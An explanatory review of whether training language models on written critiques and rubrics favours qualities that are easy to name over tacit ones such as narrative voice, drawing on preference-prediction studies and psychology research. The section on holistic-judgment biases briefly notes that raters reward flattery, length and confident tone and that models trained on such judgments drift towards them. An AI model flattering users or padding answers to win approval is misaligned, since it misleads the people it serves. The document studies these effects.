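# Legibility bias when models learn from natural-language criticism

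## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Language models learn partly from feedback, in which a person or another model judges their outputs and training shifts them towards outputs that are judged better. In the early years, the judge usually just picked the better of two answers. Increasingly, the feedback consists of words, such as comments on a draft, lists of written criteria or the judge's reasons. Legibility bias is the tendency of training on stated criticism to improve qualities that are easy to name more than equally valued qualities that are hard to name.

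Suppose a model writes a short story about a man clearing out his late father's workshop, and an experienced editor reads it. She can say at once that the ending is weak, because a letter nobody has mentioned turns up and explains everything, and that the adjective "quiet" appears eleven times. She also finds the narrator's voice lifeless. She and her colleagues would all pick this narrator out of twenty manuscripts as the lifeless one, but when she tries to write down why, she can only write "flat". The model's next draft prepares the reader for the ending and uses "quiet" only once, but the voice is just as lifeless.

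Voice in this case is a tacit quality, meaning that competent judges respond to it but cannot describe it well enough for someone else to apply the description. If the same exchange is repeated over many thousands of stories, the model may learn to write good endings in a lifeless voice. Or it may learn voice too, from hints in the criticism or from what it already knows about fiction.

### Preferences, critiques and rubrics

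Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of output y given prompt x. A reward is a number that scores an output. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more probable, to raise the policy's average reward over the prompts it will receive. Obtaining the reward is the hard part, because nobody can write a formula that scores how good a story is.

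Training on preferences avoids this problem by asking people only for choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify and to the "often inexpressible nature" of what an individual wants. People compare two outputs to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains against the reward model's scores. In the standard Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives each output a score r and predicts that a judge will prefer output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The formula doesn't include the judge's reasons. Some companies ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce even that to a binary choice before training. When the editor picks the livelier of two stories, her choice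 reflects the voice along with everything else she responded to. This is a holistic judgment, made without scoring separate criteria, so it doesn't show which feature decided her choice.

A critique is a written comment on what is wrong or right with a particular output, and sometimes on how to change it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast text, which can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a fix, with the usual signal, which they put at one bit per attempt. In their set-up, a critic reads the prompt and the model's first attempt and writes a comment, which the model sees when it writes a second attempt. Training then aims to improve the model's first attempts, because ordinary users will not supply a critic. Constitutional AI is an older, related method from Anthropic. As Lambert describes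 it, the model criticises its own answer against a written principle and revises it, over several rounds, and developers then train it on the final revision.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judge uses to check an output. In training, the judge is typically another language model, and the total score can serve as the reward. Lambert reprints an example for a prompt requesting five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its first criterion is that the response lists exactly five artifacts, which anyone can check by counting. Its fifth is that the response conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery. This names a quality without saying what produces it, so the judge has to rely on taste. Similarly, an editor could add "the voice is alive" to a rubric for short stories, but that wouldn't help a judge with no ear for voices. Here, a quality counts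 as easy to name only if the words let another reader find it.

### Where the idea comes from

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of such qualities. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension* (*Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, infed). People recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet almost any description they give of it fits millions of others. Polanyi mentions that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, and that the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. He explains that we recognise a whole by relying on its details without attending to them. When we do attend to them, we can lose the whole, as when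 someone says "table" twenty times, listening to the sound, and the word stops seeming to mean anything.

Polanyi still thought words were useful. He believed that taking a whole apart can deepen one's understanding of it, provided one puts it back together afterwards. He also believed that a teacher can pass on a skill she cannot define, because an intelligent pupil works out from her instructions what she was unable to tell him. This second point is the best theoretical reason to doubt that legibility bias is large. A language model has read more fiction than any human pupil, so a criticism as brief as "flat" may be enough for it to work out what the critic could not explain.

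The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the ways states make a society readable to distant officials. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) begins with a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Those names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77". Written criteria are like the route number in that they let a judge who does not know the territory reach a definite answer, but they leave out what the locals know.

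Scott was more concerned with what happens when people act on the simplified picture. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a fair proxy for size, so peasants began to build with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials measured forests only by their yield of timber and firewood. Foresters then replanted them to suit that measure, with straight rows of a single species, all the same age. Yields held steady at low cost for nearly a century, even though the new forests lacked the underbrush, deadfalls and litter that had helped build the soil. Eventually timber growth also declined steeply. This harm came from the replanting rather than the measurement itself. These cases are not evidence about language models, which are trained very differently, but they show how neglect of an unmeasured quality can turn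 into its destruction.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to reasoning in *Limits to Legibility* (2022), an essay that argues against demands for fully transparent argument. Its example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Part of AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which anyone can write out. The more important part is a neural network whose output amounts to a feeling about how promising a position is, learned from a huge number of games. Kulveit suggests that people work similarly, with one process that reaches conclusions and another that produces justifications for them. A person may reach a conclusion through the first process and then attach a plausible argument to it, so refuting the argument hardly changes the person's mind. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a weaker player.

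If the editor's written reasons are justifications of this kind, a model that learns from them learns from something other than what influenced her decision. Kulveit was writing about people, largely from introspection, so the essay describes a mechanism to look for but doesn't measure it.

### Another meaning of "legible"

AI researchers also call a model's output legible when a person can easily follow and check it, as with a proof that sets out every step. Legibility in Scott's sense, applied to criticism, is a property of the standard used to judge the output. A standard is legible if the judge can put it into words that others can use. Either kind of legibility can occur without the other. A mathematician may verify a short proof line by line and find it beautiful without being able to say why. An editor who has no means of checking a technical report may still point out that a citation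 is missing. Legibility bias concerns standards, but a model with a strong legibility bias could well produce outputs that are very easy to check, because clear exposition is one of the qualities that critics name easily.

### Omission, uneven gain and loss

The suspicion that words leave something out covers three separate claims, each of which demands more than the one before.

1. Omission: the critic's words convey less about quality than the critic's own overall judgment does.
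2. Uneven gain: training on the words improves named qualities more than unnamed ones, compared with training on holistic judgments.
3. Loss: after training on the words, unnamed qualities are worse than they were in the untrained model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage of training.

Omission concerns critics, and a researcher could test for it without training a policy, by measuring how well someone who sees only the comments can reconstruct the verdicts. There is good reason to expect some omission. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied seven creative fields and found in all of them that models trained on examples predict shared preferences better than the best set of written criteria the team could assemble.

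Let ΔN be the improvement in the easily named qualities over training, and ΔU the improvement in the hard-to-name ones, both measured by how much they matter to readers. Uneven gain means that ΔN − ΔU is larger after training on words than after training on holistic judgments. Loss means that ΔU is negative after training on words.

Omission does not guarantee uneven gain, because improving one quality can improve another. A model that learns to prepare its endings may have to keep better track of who its narrator is, which could improve the voice even if no one mentions it. The model might also, like Polanyi's able pupil, work out what the critic left unsaid. Uneven gain could also appear without omission, if the editor managed to describe the voice but the model acted only on her remark about the adjective. Loss requires a conflict between what the critic names and what she does not. Suppose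 the repeated "quiet" was a habit of the narrator's and the only sign that a particular person was speaking. A model that learned to remove every repetition would remove that sign as well.

Critiques could produce uneven gains and still be the better training signal overall, since a critique contains far more information than a choice between two stories. A model trained on critiques might do much better on endings than a model trained on choices, and only slightly better on voice. Readers would rightly prefer its stories, even though it would still show a legibility bias.

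### Why the comparison is with holistic judgments

Researchers have known for years that holistic preferences distort training, so flaws in the prose of a model trained on written criticism don't necessarily come from the criticism being in words. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used models that are now long out of date, but its question was about human raters. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each of 900 outputs contained each of ten types of error. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. When the researchers fitted the overall scores to the errors, a refusal to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the material in the request lowered it much less.

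The researchers then had models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone, hid the instruction from the raters, and checked a sample of answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply come across as assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They called this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

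Lambert lists further biases in preference data. Raters give too much weight to the opening words of an answer, and they reward flattery, length and heavy formatting. Longer answers can seem more thorough to someone judging quickly, and models trained on such judgments become wordy. So if a model trained on critiques writes long, confident stories that end with a tidy lesson, that is not by itself evidence of legibility bias, because a model trained on bare preferences might write the same stories.

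Accuracy is among the easiest qualities to name, but raters neglect factual errors because checking takes effort. A critic who has to list the errors might attend to them properly. Holistic judgment therefore misses some problems that stated criticism is good at catching. The overall impression can also affect ratings on named criteria. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, raters marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

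A fair test must also hold the judge constant. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and a language model's judgment less than a cent, so developers have a strong incentive to get written feedback from models. His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while preference data from models are consistent but have a good deal of bias. Comparing a model trained on machine-written critiques with one trained on human choices would therefore confuse the effect of written feedback with the effect of who gave it.

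The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one model on the same stories, one from judges' comments and the other from judges' choices. Different judges from the same pool would supply the comments and the choices, since writing reasons might change a judge's choice. Readers who had seen none of the criticism would then compare stories from the two trained copies and the original model, in pairs matched for length and tone. A rubric could not replace these readers because it would miss the qualities in dispute. If the copy trained on comments wrote better endings than the other copy but had a weaker voice, that would be legibility bias. If both copies wrote better endings than the original but neither improved its voice, the likelier explanation would be that voice is hard to learn from any feedback, not just from comments.

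## How much of quality can be put into words

Spangher and colleagues measured what written criteria omit by comparing them with models trained on examples as predictors of people's preferences. The comparison covered seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

Their dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. The team collected choices that people had already made instead of asking for ratings, partly because people under observation tend to report the preferences they can explain. The choices come from gatekeepers, such as a conference that accepts or rejects a paper, from curators who pick a few winners from a pool, and from crowds who vote. About 300 million of the judgments are totals of crowd votes and other engagement. The dataset supports 42 prediction tasks, and the comparisons across fields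 use only the 28 for which the team had a complete set of predictors.

### Three predictors

One task is to tell stories with high votes from the rest on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a shared prompt and readers vote on them. The team built three predictors for this task, as in every other field.

1. **Programs.** These compute something from the text and give the same answer every time. A language model wrote one to check for a plot arc. It awards points for length, for the number of paragraphs, and for whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" become denser after the opening third. It can't tell whether one event causes another.
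2. **Programs plus written criteria.** For stories, the most useful criteria include deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that wouldn't stumble if read aloud, and small tensions that keep the pages turning. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, reads the story with one criterion at a time and answers 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable". Another model learns from the votes how to combine these scores.
3. **The full model.** This is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the texts and their verdicts. The team trained versions with and without the criterion scores as extra input and used whichever did better.

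The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-vote story above a randomly chosen low-vote one, so guessing gives 0.5. The programs reach 0.609, the written criteria raise that to 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. The articulability gap is the difference between the last two, 0.127.

Some verdicts are much easier to predict than others, so the team also expresses the gap as a proportion:

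articulated share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

The paper's printed formula has the full model's AUC in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make every share 100%. According to the surrounding definitions, the numerator should have the criteria's AUC instead, and that version reproduces the published results. For the stories, it gives 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%.

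The 57% is a share of what the full model can predict beyond chance, so it doesn't mean that 57% of what makes a story good can be stated. Readers may share tastes that an eight-billion-parameter model has failed to learn, and the calculation leaves those out.

### The search for missing criteria

Searching longer for criteria would probably not have closed the gap. To find criteria, the team showed several language models the texts that the current criteria had misjudged, asked for new criteria that would explain the errors, scored every text on them and repeated the process. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve flattens towards 0.668.

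The team then estimated the value of the criteria it had not found, with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. The larger the share of new species in a biologist's latest catch, the more species probably remain unseen. Here each criterion is a species, and μ is the fraction of proposals in the last round that nobody had made before. If G is the AUC gained by mining so far, the estimated limit on what remains is G × μ / (1 − μ). For stories, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, so further mining should add at most 0.009 to the AUC.

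This assumes that the most valuable criteria turn up first. New criteria never ran out, and in most campaigns at least a third of the last round's proposals were new, but the new criteria soon stopped improving the predictions. The mining could still have missed a rare but very valuable criterion. Spangher and colleagues calculate that one such criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of mining to close the gap for stories.

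The limit is less secure than the paper's main text suggests. According to a footnote, it held at all 30 points where the team cut a search short and compared the prediction with what later rounds found, but according to the appendix, it held at 18 of them, with most failures in the early rounds. When the team added criteria discovered by rival methods to its own, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the improvement that the limit allowed. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, on ten of thirteen tasks. The formula estimates what one search procedure would still find if it kept going, and other procedures can find more.

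Spangher and colleagues accounted for this by computing a higher ceiling from the combined criteria plus the allowance for undiscovered ones. The share that the criteria didn't explain fell from 38% to 21%, averaged over the thirteen tasks, so another method could put nearly half of the apparent gap into words. The full model still led by at least 0.01 on eleven of the thirteen tasks, and by 0.08 on stories.

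### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model's lead might also come from shortcuts. On a question-and-answer site, for example, early answers collect more votes because more people see them. A model that can infer from the text which answer came first will predict votes without recognising a good answer.

The team looked for such cues in three ways. It scrambled the words of each text, since a criterion that still predicts the verdict afterwards must depend on something like length or vocabulary. It checked whether a criterion still worked among texts from the same period or on the same topic. It also asked a language model whether the criterion measured the work itself or the circumstances in which it was posted or collected. To check the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others. The tests detected the mark even when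 the criterion described it as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline".

After identifying a cue, the team compared only texts that shared it, deleted it from the texts, or subtracted its estimated effect from the model's score. For stories, subtracting the effects of 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. This raises the articulated share to 70%, or 72% using the rounded figure of 0.73 in the main text.

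Some of the 70 cues may be relevant to quality. Those that best predicted votes include choppy paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation, and choppy paragraphs are part of the voice of a narrator who speaks in short bursts. The subtraction also removes any real merit that tends to accompany a cue, for example if longer stories also tend to be better. The authors therefore treat 0.737 as a lower limit on how much of quality the full model captures.

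The articulated share for stories therefore depends on two choices, one about the criteria and one about the full model:

| Criteria used | Full model as trained (0.792) | Full model with cues removed (0.737) |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own (0.665) | 57% | 70% |
| All methods, plus the allowance for undiscovered criteria (0.712) | 73% | 89% |

The 89% is calculated from Spangher and colleagues' figures, but they don't report it themselves. It is biased in favour of words, because the full model has lost certain cues while the criteria keep any help they got from them. The 57% is biased the other way. An estimate between the two seems reasonable, though it may fall over time, because the full model for stories was still improving by about 0.03 with each doubling of its training data.

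In most other fields the evidence is weaker. After the same subtraction, the full model still outperformed the criteria on only three of thirteen tasks: story votes, citations of research papers, and a task about public comments on regulations, where the lead was within the noise. The authors consider the other ten results uninformative because the correction is so severe. That is fair, but it leaves stories and citations as the only two cases with good evidence that shortcuts don't explain the whole gap.

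### Differences between fields

The table gives one or two tasks from each field, using the team's own criteria and the full model before the subtraction of cues.

| Task | Programs | Plus written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: votes on answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Mathematics: votes on answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Law: regulator responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
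| Journalism: BBC most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Academia: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Humour: votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Fiction: votes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Fiction: editors' best-of list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |

Overall, the articulated share of quality is an estimated 85% or more in coding, mathematics, law and journalism. Peer review and creative writing have the largest gaps, at 34–39%. The gap also varies considerably between tasks within a field, reaching 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Developers often train models in those two fields with automatic checks of correctness, but in mathematics such checks barely helped predict which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. The asker wants an answer they can follow, and a program that checks formulas can't measure that.

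The team had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate, so the result for jokes surprised them. Programs alone do poorly, but written criteria recover 85% of what the full model predicts about votes. One of the two best criteria is whether the joke sets up one reading and then switches to another, which a comedy teacher could explain to a student. The other is whether people would want to share the joke. That is close to whether it will be popular, which a judge can predict well only if it already knows what people on the internet find funny. So the 85% shows that a language model can apply the criteria, but not that someone with no sense of humour could.

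Within fiction, crowds are at 57% and editors show no gap. The editors' result is no evidence that they can state their taste, because both predictors, with and without words, performed close to chance on their choices. Those choices come from one source, the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short stories. The losing stories had already made the longlist, so an editor had admired all of them. The team also had only 1,568 of these stories, compared with about 77,000 for training the model of crowd votes.

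The 28 tasks together give better support for a difference between curators and crowds. Curators' choices are the most articulable and crowd votes the least, and the gap tends to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (a rank correlation of 0.46). In academia the differences are small, with articulated shares of 64% for papers singled out as conference highlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues relate the pattern to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which is held in group norms that change too often for anyone to write down. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that curators have to defend their selections and so favour work whose merits they can state.

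### When the criteria and the full model disagree

To measure how often the criteria would lead someone to pick the wrong text, which a difference in AUC doesn't show, the team had each predictor choose one text from a group, such as the stories written for a single prompt, and checked whether people had chosen it too. Selection regret is the full model's success rate minus that of the criteria. The disagreement odds compare how often each picked the text people chose, counting only the cases where their picks differed.

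| Task | Selection regret | Disagreement odds in favour of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 17.1 points | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 6.7 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers chosen as conference highlights | 6.5 points | 1.3 to 1 |
| Votes on stories | 6.1 points | 1.5 to 1 |

For stories, the full model finds a winner on about six more prompts per hundred, with a 95% interval from one to eleven. Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks. The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much is lost by relying on criteria in a particular field. Accepted mathematics answers have a smaller gap than votes on mathematics answers but a much larger regret, because a slight misjudgment matters more when the candidates are close in quality.

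The team also compared the predictors on machine-written text. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses, using three language models and six sets of instructions, and added real human stories. Each predictor then ranked the pool. On average, the text the full model ranked first came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the text the criteria ranked first reached only the 60th percentile of the full model's. The team presents this as an analogue of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They write in the abstract that articulating preference "shifts it away from the tacit dimension".

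The experiment doesn't establish that much. Nobody trained a policy, and no reader judged the generated texts, so either ranking could be wrong. The design also makes the asymmetry likely, because the full model has access to most of what the criteria measure and has learned things they leave out. A text picked at random would land at the 50th percentile on average, so choosing by the criteria still moved the selection towards texts the full model scores highly, though less far than possible. The unstated qualities might still have got worse, but the rankings can't settle that because the full model's score mixes them with the stated ones. The result is consistent with omission but doesn't test for uneven gain and loss.

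In one of these disagreements, over a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The scene had perfect scores for escalation and payoff, and zero on both criteria that concern voice. The full model favoured a first-person account without dialogue that had the opposite scores. The list of criteria therefore already included voice, and the judge recognised it in the second story, but the two predictors had learned from the votes to give it different weights. A critic who can name a quality may still give it too little weight, and more vocabulary would not correct that.

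Better weighting wouldn't close the whole gap, though. The team tried several other ways of combining the criterion scores, and none improved the result. It also tried to reconstruct the full model's ranking of stories from those scores, but the correlation was only 0.56. Adding the part it could not reconstruct raised the criteria's AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, which accounts for 85% of the gap.

### What a name leaves unspecified

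Two people then read 50 texts per task that the full model scored high and the criteria scored low, and described what those texts had in common. In 62% of the texts they pointed to something on the page, most often clear writing or a twist. In another 22% they pointed to a quality that depends on comparison with other work, usually novelty. Although these qualities have ordinary names, the team closed no more than 0.025 of the gap when they tried to account for it with the annotators' observations. Naming the features that the full model had learned internally worked no better.

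This resembles the editor's "flat". A judge can confirm that a story has a twist, but readers care whether the twist works. Novelty is a different problem, because the judge reads one story at a time, whereas the full model has trained on tens of thousands of stories from the same forum and may have learned which ideas are worn out there. An editor who had followed the forum for years could perhaps apply the criterion "this is new" very well. If so, the word "new" is adequate, and the judge lacks the experience to apply it.

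How much of quality can be put into words therefore depends on the judge that applies them. When Spangher and colleagues gave the same 45 story criteria to five judges, the AUC ranged from 0.619 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.660 with Gemma 4 31B. The programs alone gave 0.612, so the weakest judge gained almost nothing from the criteria. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031, too little to close the gap for stories. But they extrapolated this estimate from judges with at most 70 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the most capable models.

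The authors define the gap as whatever a particular set of criteria and judges did not predict, and they say they have not shown that it is tacit knowledge of the kind a person has.

### Can seventy examples be enough?

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different picture. Its method, Auto-Rubric, starts with pairs of answers in which one is preferred. For each pair, a language model writes a rubric to explain the preference, then checks whether a judge using that rubric picks the preferred answer. If not, it revises the rubric, up to ten times. The method then builds a small set from these rubrics by repeatedly adding the one that differs most in meaning from those already chosen. It stops when new rubrics mostly repeat the old ones, which happened after 70 pairs. The final rubric has five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance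 with the request and clear presentation.

Using this rubric, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% on four benchmarks that test whether a judge prefers the best of several answers. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million preference pairs, averaged 82.0%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the signals used to align models are highly compressible, and that a small set of rubrics underlies human preferences.

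This result conflicts much less with a large articulability gap than it first seems to, because the judge already averaged 81.8% without the rubric. That matched the trained reward model, and the rubric added less than three points. Even with the rubric, the judge stayed below the best trained reward model in the comparison, which averaged 90.9%. Seventy examples can provide a useful reminder to a judge that has learned most of the relevant preferences elsewhere, but they help a weaker judge much less. On RewardBench 2, one of the four benchmarks, the same rubric raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%, but Llama 3.1 8B only from 43.8% to 45.4%.

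The two studies also differ in how much unstated judgment can affect their results. In Auto-Rubric, the judge reads both answers together with the rubric and gives one overall verdict, so it can respond to qualities that the rubric omits. Spangher and colleagues pass on only the separate scores for each criterion, so a quality without a criterion can affect the result only by influencing another criterion's score. This makes their design the better test of what the words themselves convey, while Auto-Rubric is a better guide to what a developer can achieve with a rubric and a capable judge.

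The benchmarks also cover different subjects. In chat, reasoning, code and safety, an answer is often worse because it contains an error or ignores an instruction, and a rubric can specify those faults. Spangher and colleagues also find that words recover most of what their full model predicts for code and mathematics. No one has shown that 70 examples would yield a rubric that predicts votes on stories.

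It is still disputed whether a compact set of criteria is also a complete one. Auto-Rubric stops when new rubrics resemble the old ones, which shows that the language model is no longer producing different criteria, but not that nothing else affects the preference. In the other study, performance on stories also levels off as criteria are added, well below that of the full model. Both sets of results are consistent with people's preferences having a fairly compact part that can be put into words and, in some fields, a substantial part that can't. The compactness is clear on jokes, where a rubric of eight criteria reached an AUC of 0.678, almost as high as the 0.689 from a list of 74.

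Part of that remainder may be easy for people to state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judges that used these lists were 27 points more accurate than judges that used rubrics written by models, and Auto-Rubric was among the methods tested. The models listed explicit instructions well but missed requirements that a thoughtful person would infer, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

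No expert wrote a rubric for Spangher and colleagues either. Their criteria came from language models and from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had already written for online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. An experienced editor who studied the misjudged stories might come up with criteria that neither source included. Until someone tries this, the measured gap is best read as a limit on how much of quality automated methods can put into words, and people may be able to express more.

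## What is lost or changed when a judge gives reasons

An editor who tried to write the missing criteria for stories would have to explain her own choices, and explaining them might change them. Asking for reasons would then make her verdicts worse as well as her critiques. Or she might make the same choices but misreport what led to them. A developer could then still trust her choice of story, but not her comments on it.

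### People who explain their preferences

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The students who wrote about the unrelated topic agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was 0.11 for the students who gave reasons.

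In a second experiment, students chose among psychology courses. One group analysed its reasons, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and then choose by them. Rating every attribute, which is close to what a rubric requires of a judge, seems instead to make judgments more moderate, so the options look more alike.

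A later experiment with posters comes closest to legibility bias. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let people choose a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. The researchers propose that people look for attributes that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. If those attributes favour another poster, people change their minds, but their original feeling eventually returns. In the same way, an editor who had to justify her choice might come to prefer the story with the well-prepared ending because she can defend it. Her verdict would then be biased before any model trained on it.

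The jam study was small, and it treats the experts as correct. The experts also relied on words, since they scored the jams on a list of named sensory qualities. Perhaps explanation only harms people who can taste more than they can put into words. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, found some support for this. Describing a wine after tasting it impaired later recognition among regular drinkers without training, but not among trained experts or people who rarely drank wine.

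The wine experiment belongs to research on verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing something can make it harder to recognise. In the original study, by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), people watched a film of a bank robbery and then either described the robber or did an unrelated task. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a *Registered Replication Report*, with more than twenty laboratories running each of two versions. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4 points when people did it straight after the film, and by 16 points when they did it twenty minutes later, shortly before the line-up.

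So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Because every line-up contained the robber, some of the drop could come from people becoming more cautious about choosing anyone. The comparison with an editor is also loose, because she can reread the story while she writes, whereas the witnesses had only their memories.

Giving reasons can also make judgments more reliable. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgments from crowd workers on whether a web page was relevant to a search query. Workers who also had to copy out a short passage from the page to support their rating gave more reliable judgments, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time to do this.

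Giving reasons meant different things for the workers and the students. A worker who has to quote a passage must find one, which guards against careless reading, and other people can check whether the passage answers the query. The students could not point to the part of a jam that made it good, so they had to construct an explanation for a feeling, and they got no feedback when it was wrong. A critic of stories does something like the workers' task when quoting the line where a plot fails, and something like the students' when explaining why a voice is lifeless.

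### Models that reason before they decide

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested how giving reasons affects judges of fiction. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, which also supplied the story votes in Spangher and colleagues' study. The winner of each pair had more votes despite being online for less time, and the team balanced the pairs so that longer stories had no advantage. The judges then predicted the winners of 2,480 newer pairs.

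A scalar reward model, which returns only a number for each story, agreed with readers on 78% of the pairs. A generative reward model, which gives its verdict as text, did equally well when it answered only "A" or "B". When the team trained generative models to write their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%.

This is fairly direct evidence that reasons can make a judge of fiction worse, because the stories and the task stayed the same. But GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons, and the smaller models learned to imitate them. When GPT-4.1 judged the test pairs itself, explaining before it answered, it agreed with readers on only 70% of them. The trained judges may therefore have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. The loss also shrank as the models grew, because judges that reasoned improved, reaching 74%, while generative judges that answered directly stayed at about the same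 level.

Fein and colleagues also analysed the explanations that untrained judges gave. Judges were right 14.8 percentage points more often when they discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy. Plot is one of the easier things to name in a story. This may mean that judges reason well about plot and badly about the rest, but it could also mean that pairs with an obvious difference in plot are easier to judge.

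Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. After a filter removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact, trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style. The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A reward model that generates reasoning before its verdict reached 81.8%, and the researchers conclude that judging such qualities may require intermediate reasoning.

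That 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and 50.3% and 62.6% in Chinese. The best scalar model scored 62.6% in English, so two of the three reasoning models had no advantage over it. The top model and one of the other reasoning models both have seven billion parameters and write out reasons, yet they are 25 points apart, so most of the top model's lead must come from something other than size or written reasons. The average for the scalar models is also doubtful, because two models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

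Ying and colleagues also tested fourteen general-purpose language models as judges. Reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.08). OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%. The prompt asked every judge for a justification, so the study compared different amounts of reasoning and did not test judges that gave no reasons.

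Outside creative writing, reasoning can help a great deal. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. They tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The four-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points on average, very unevenly spread:

| Part of RewardBench | No reasoning | With a rubric, no reasoning | With reasoning |
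|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

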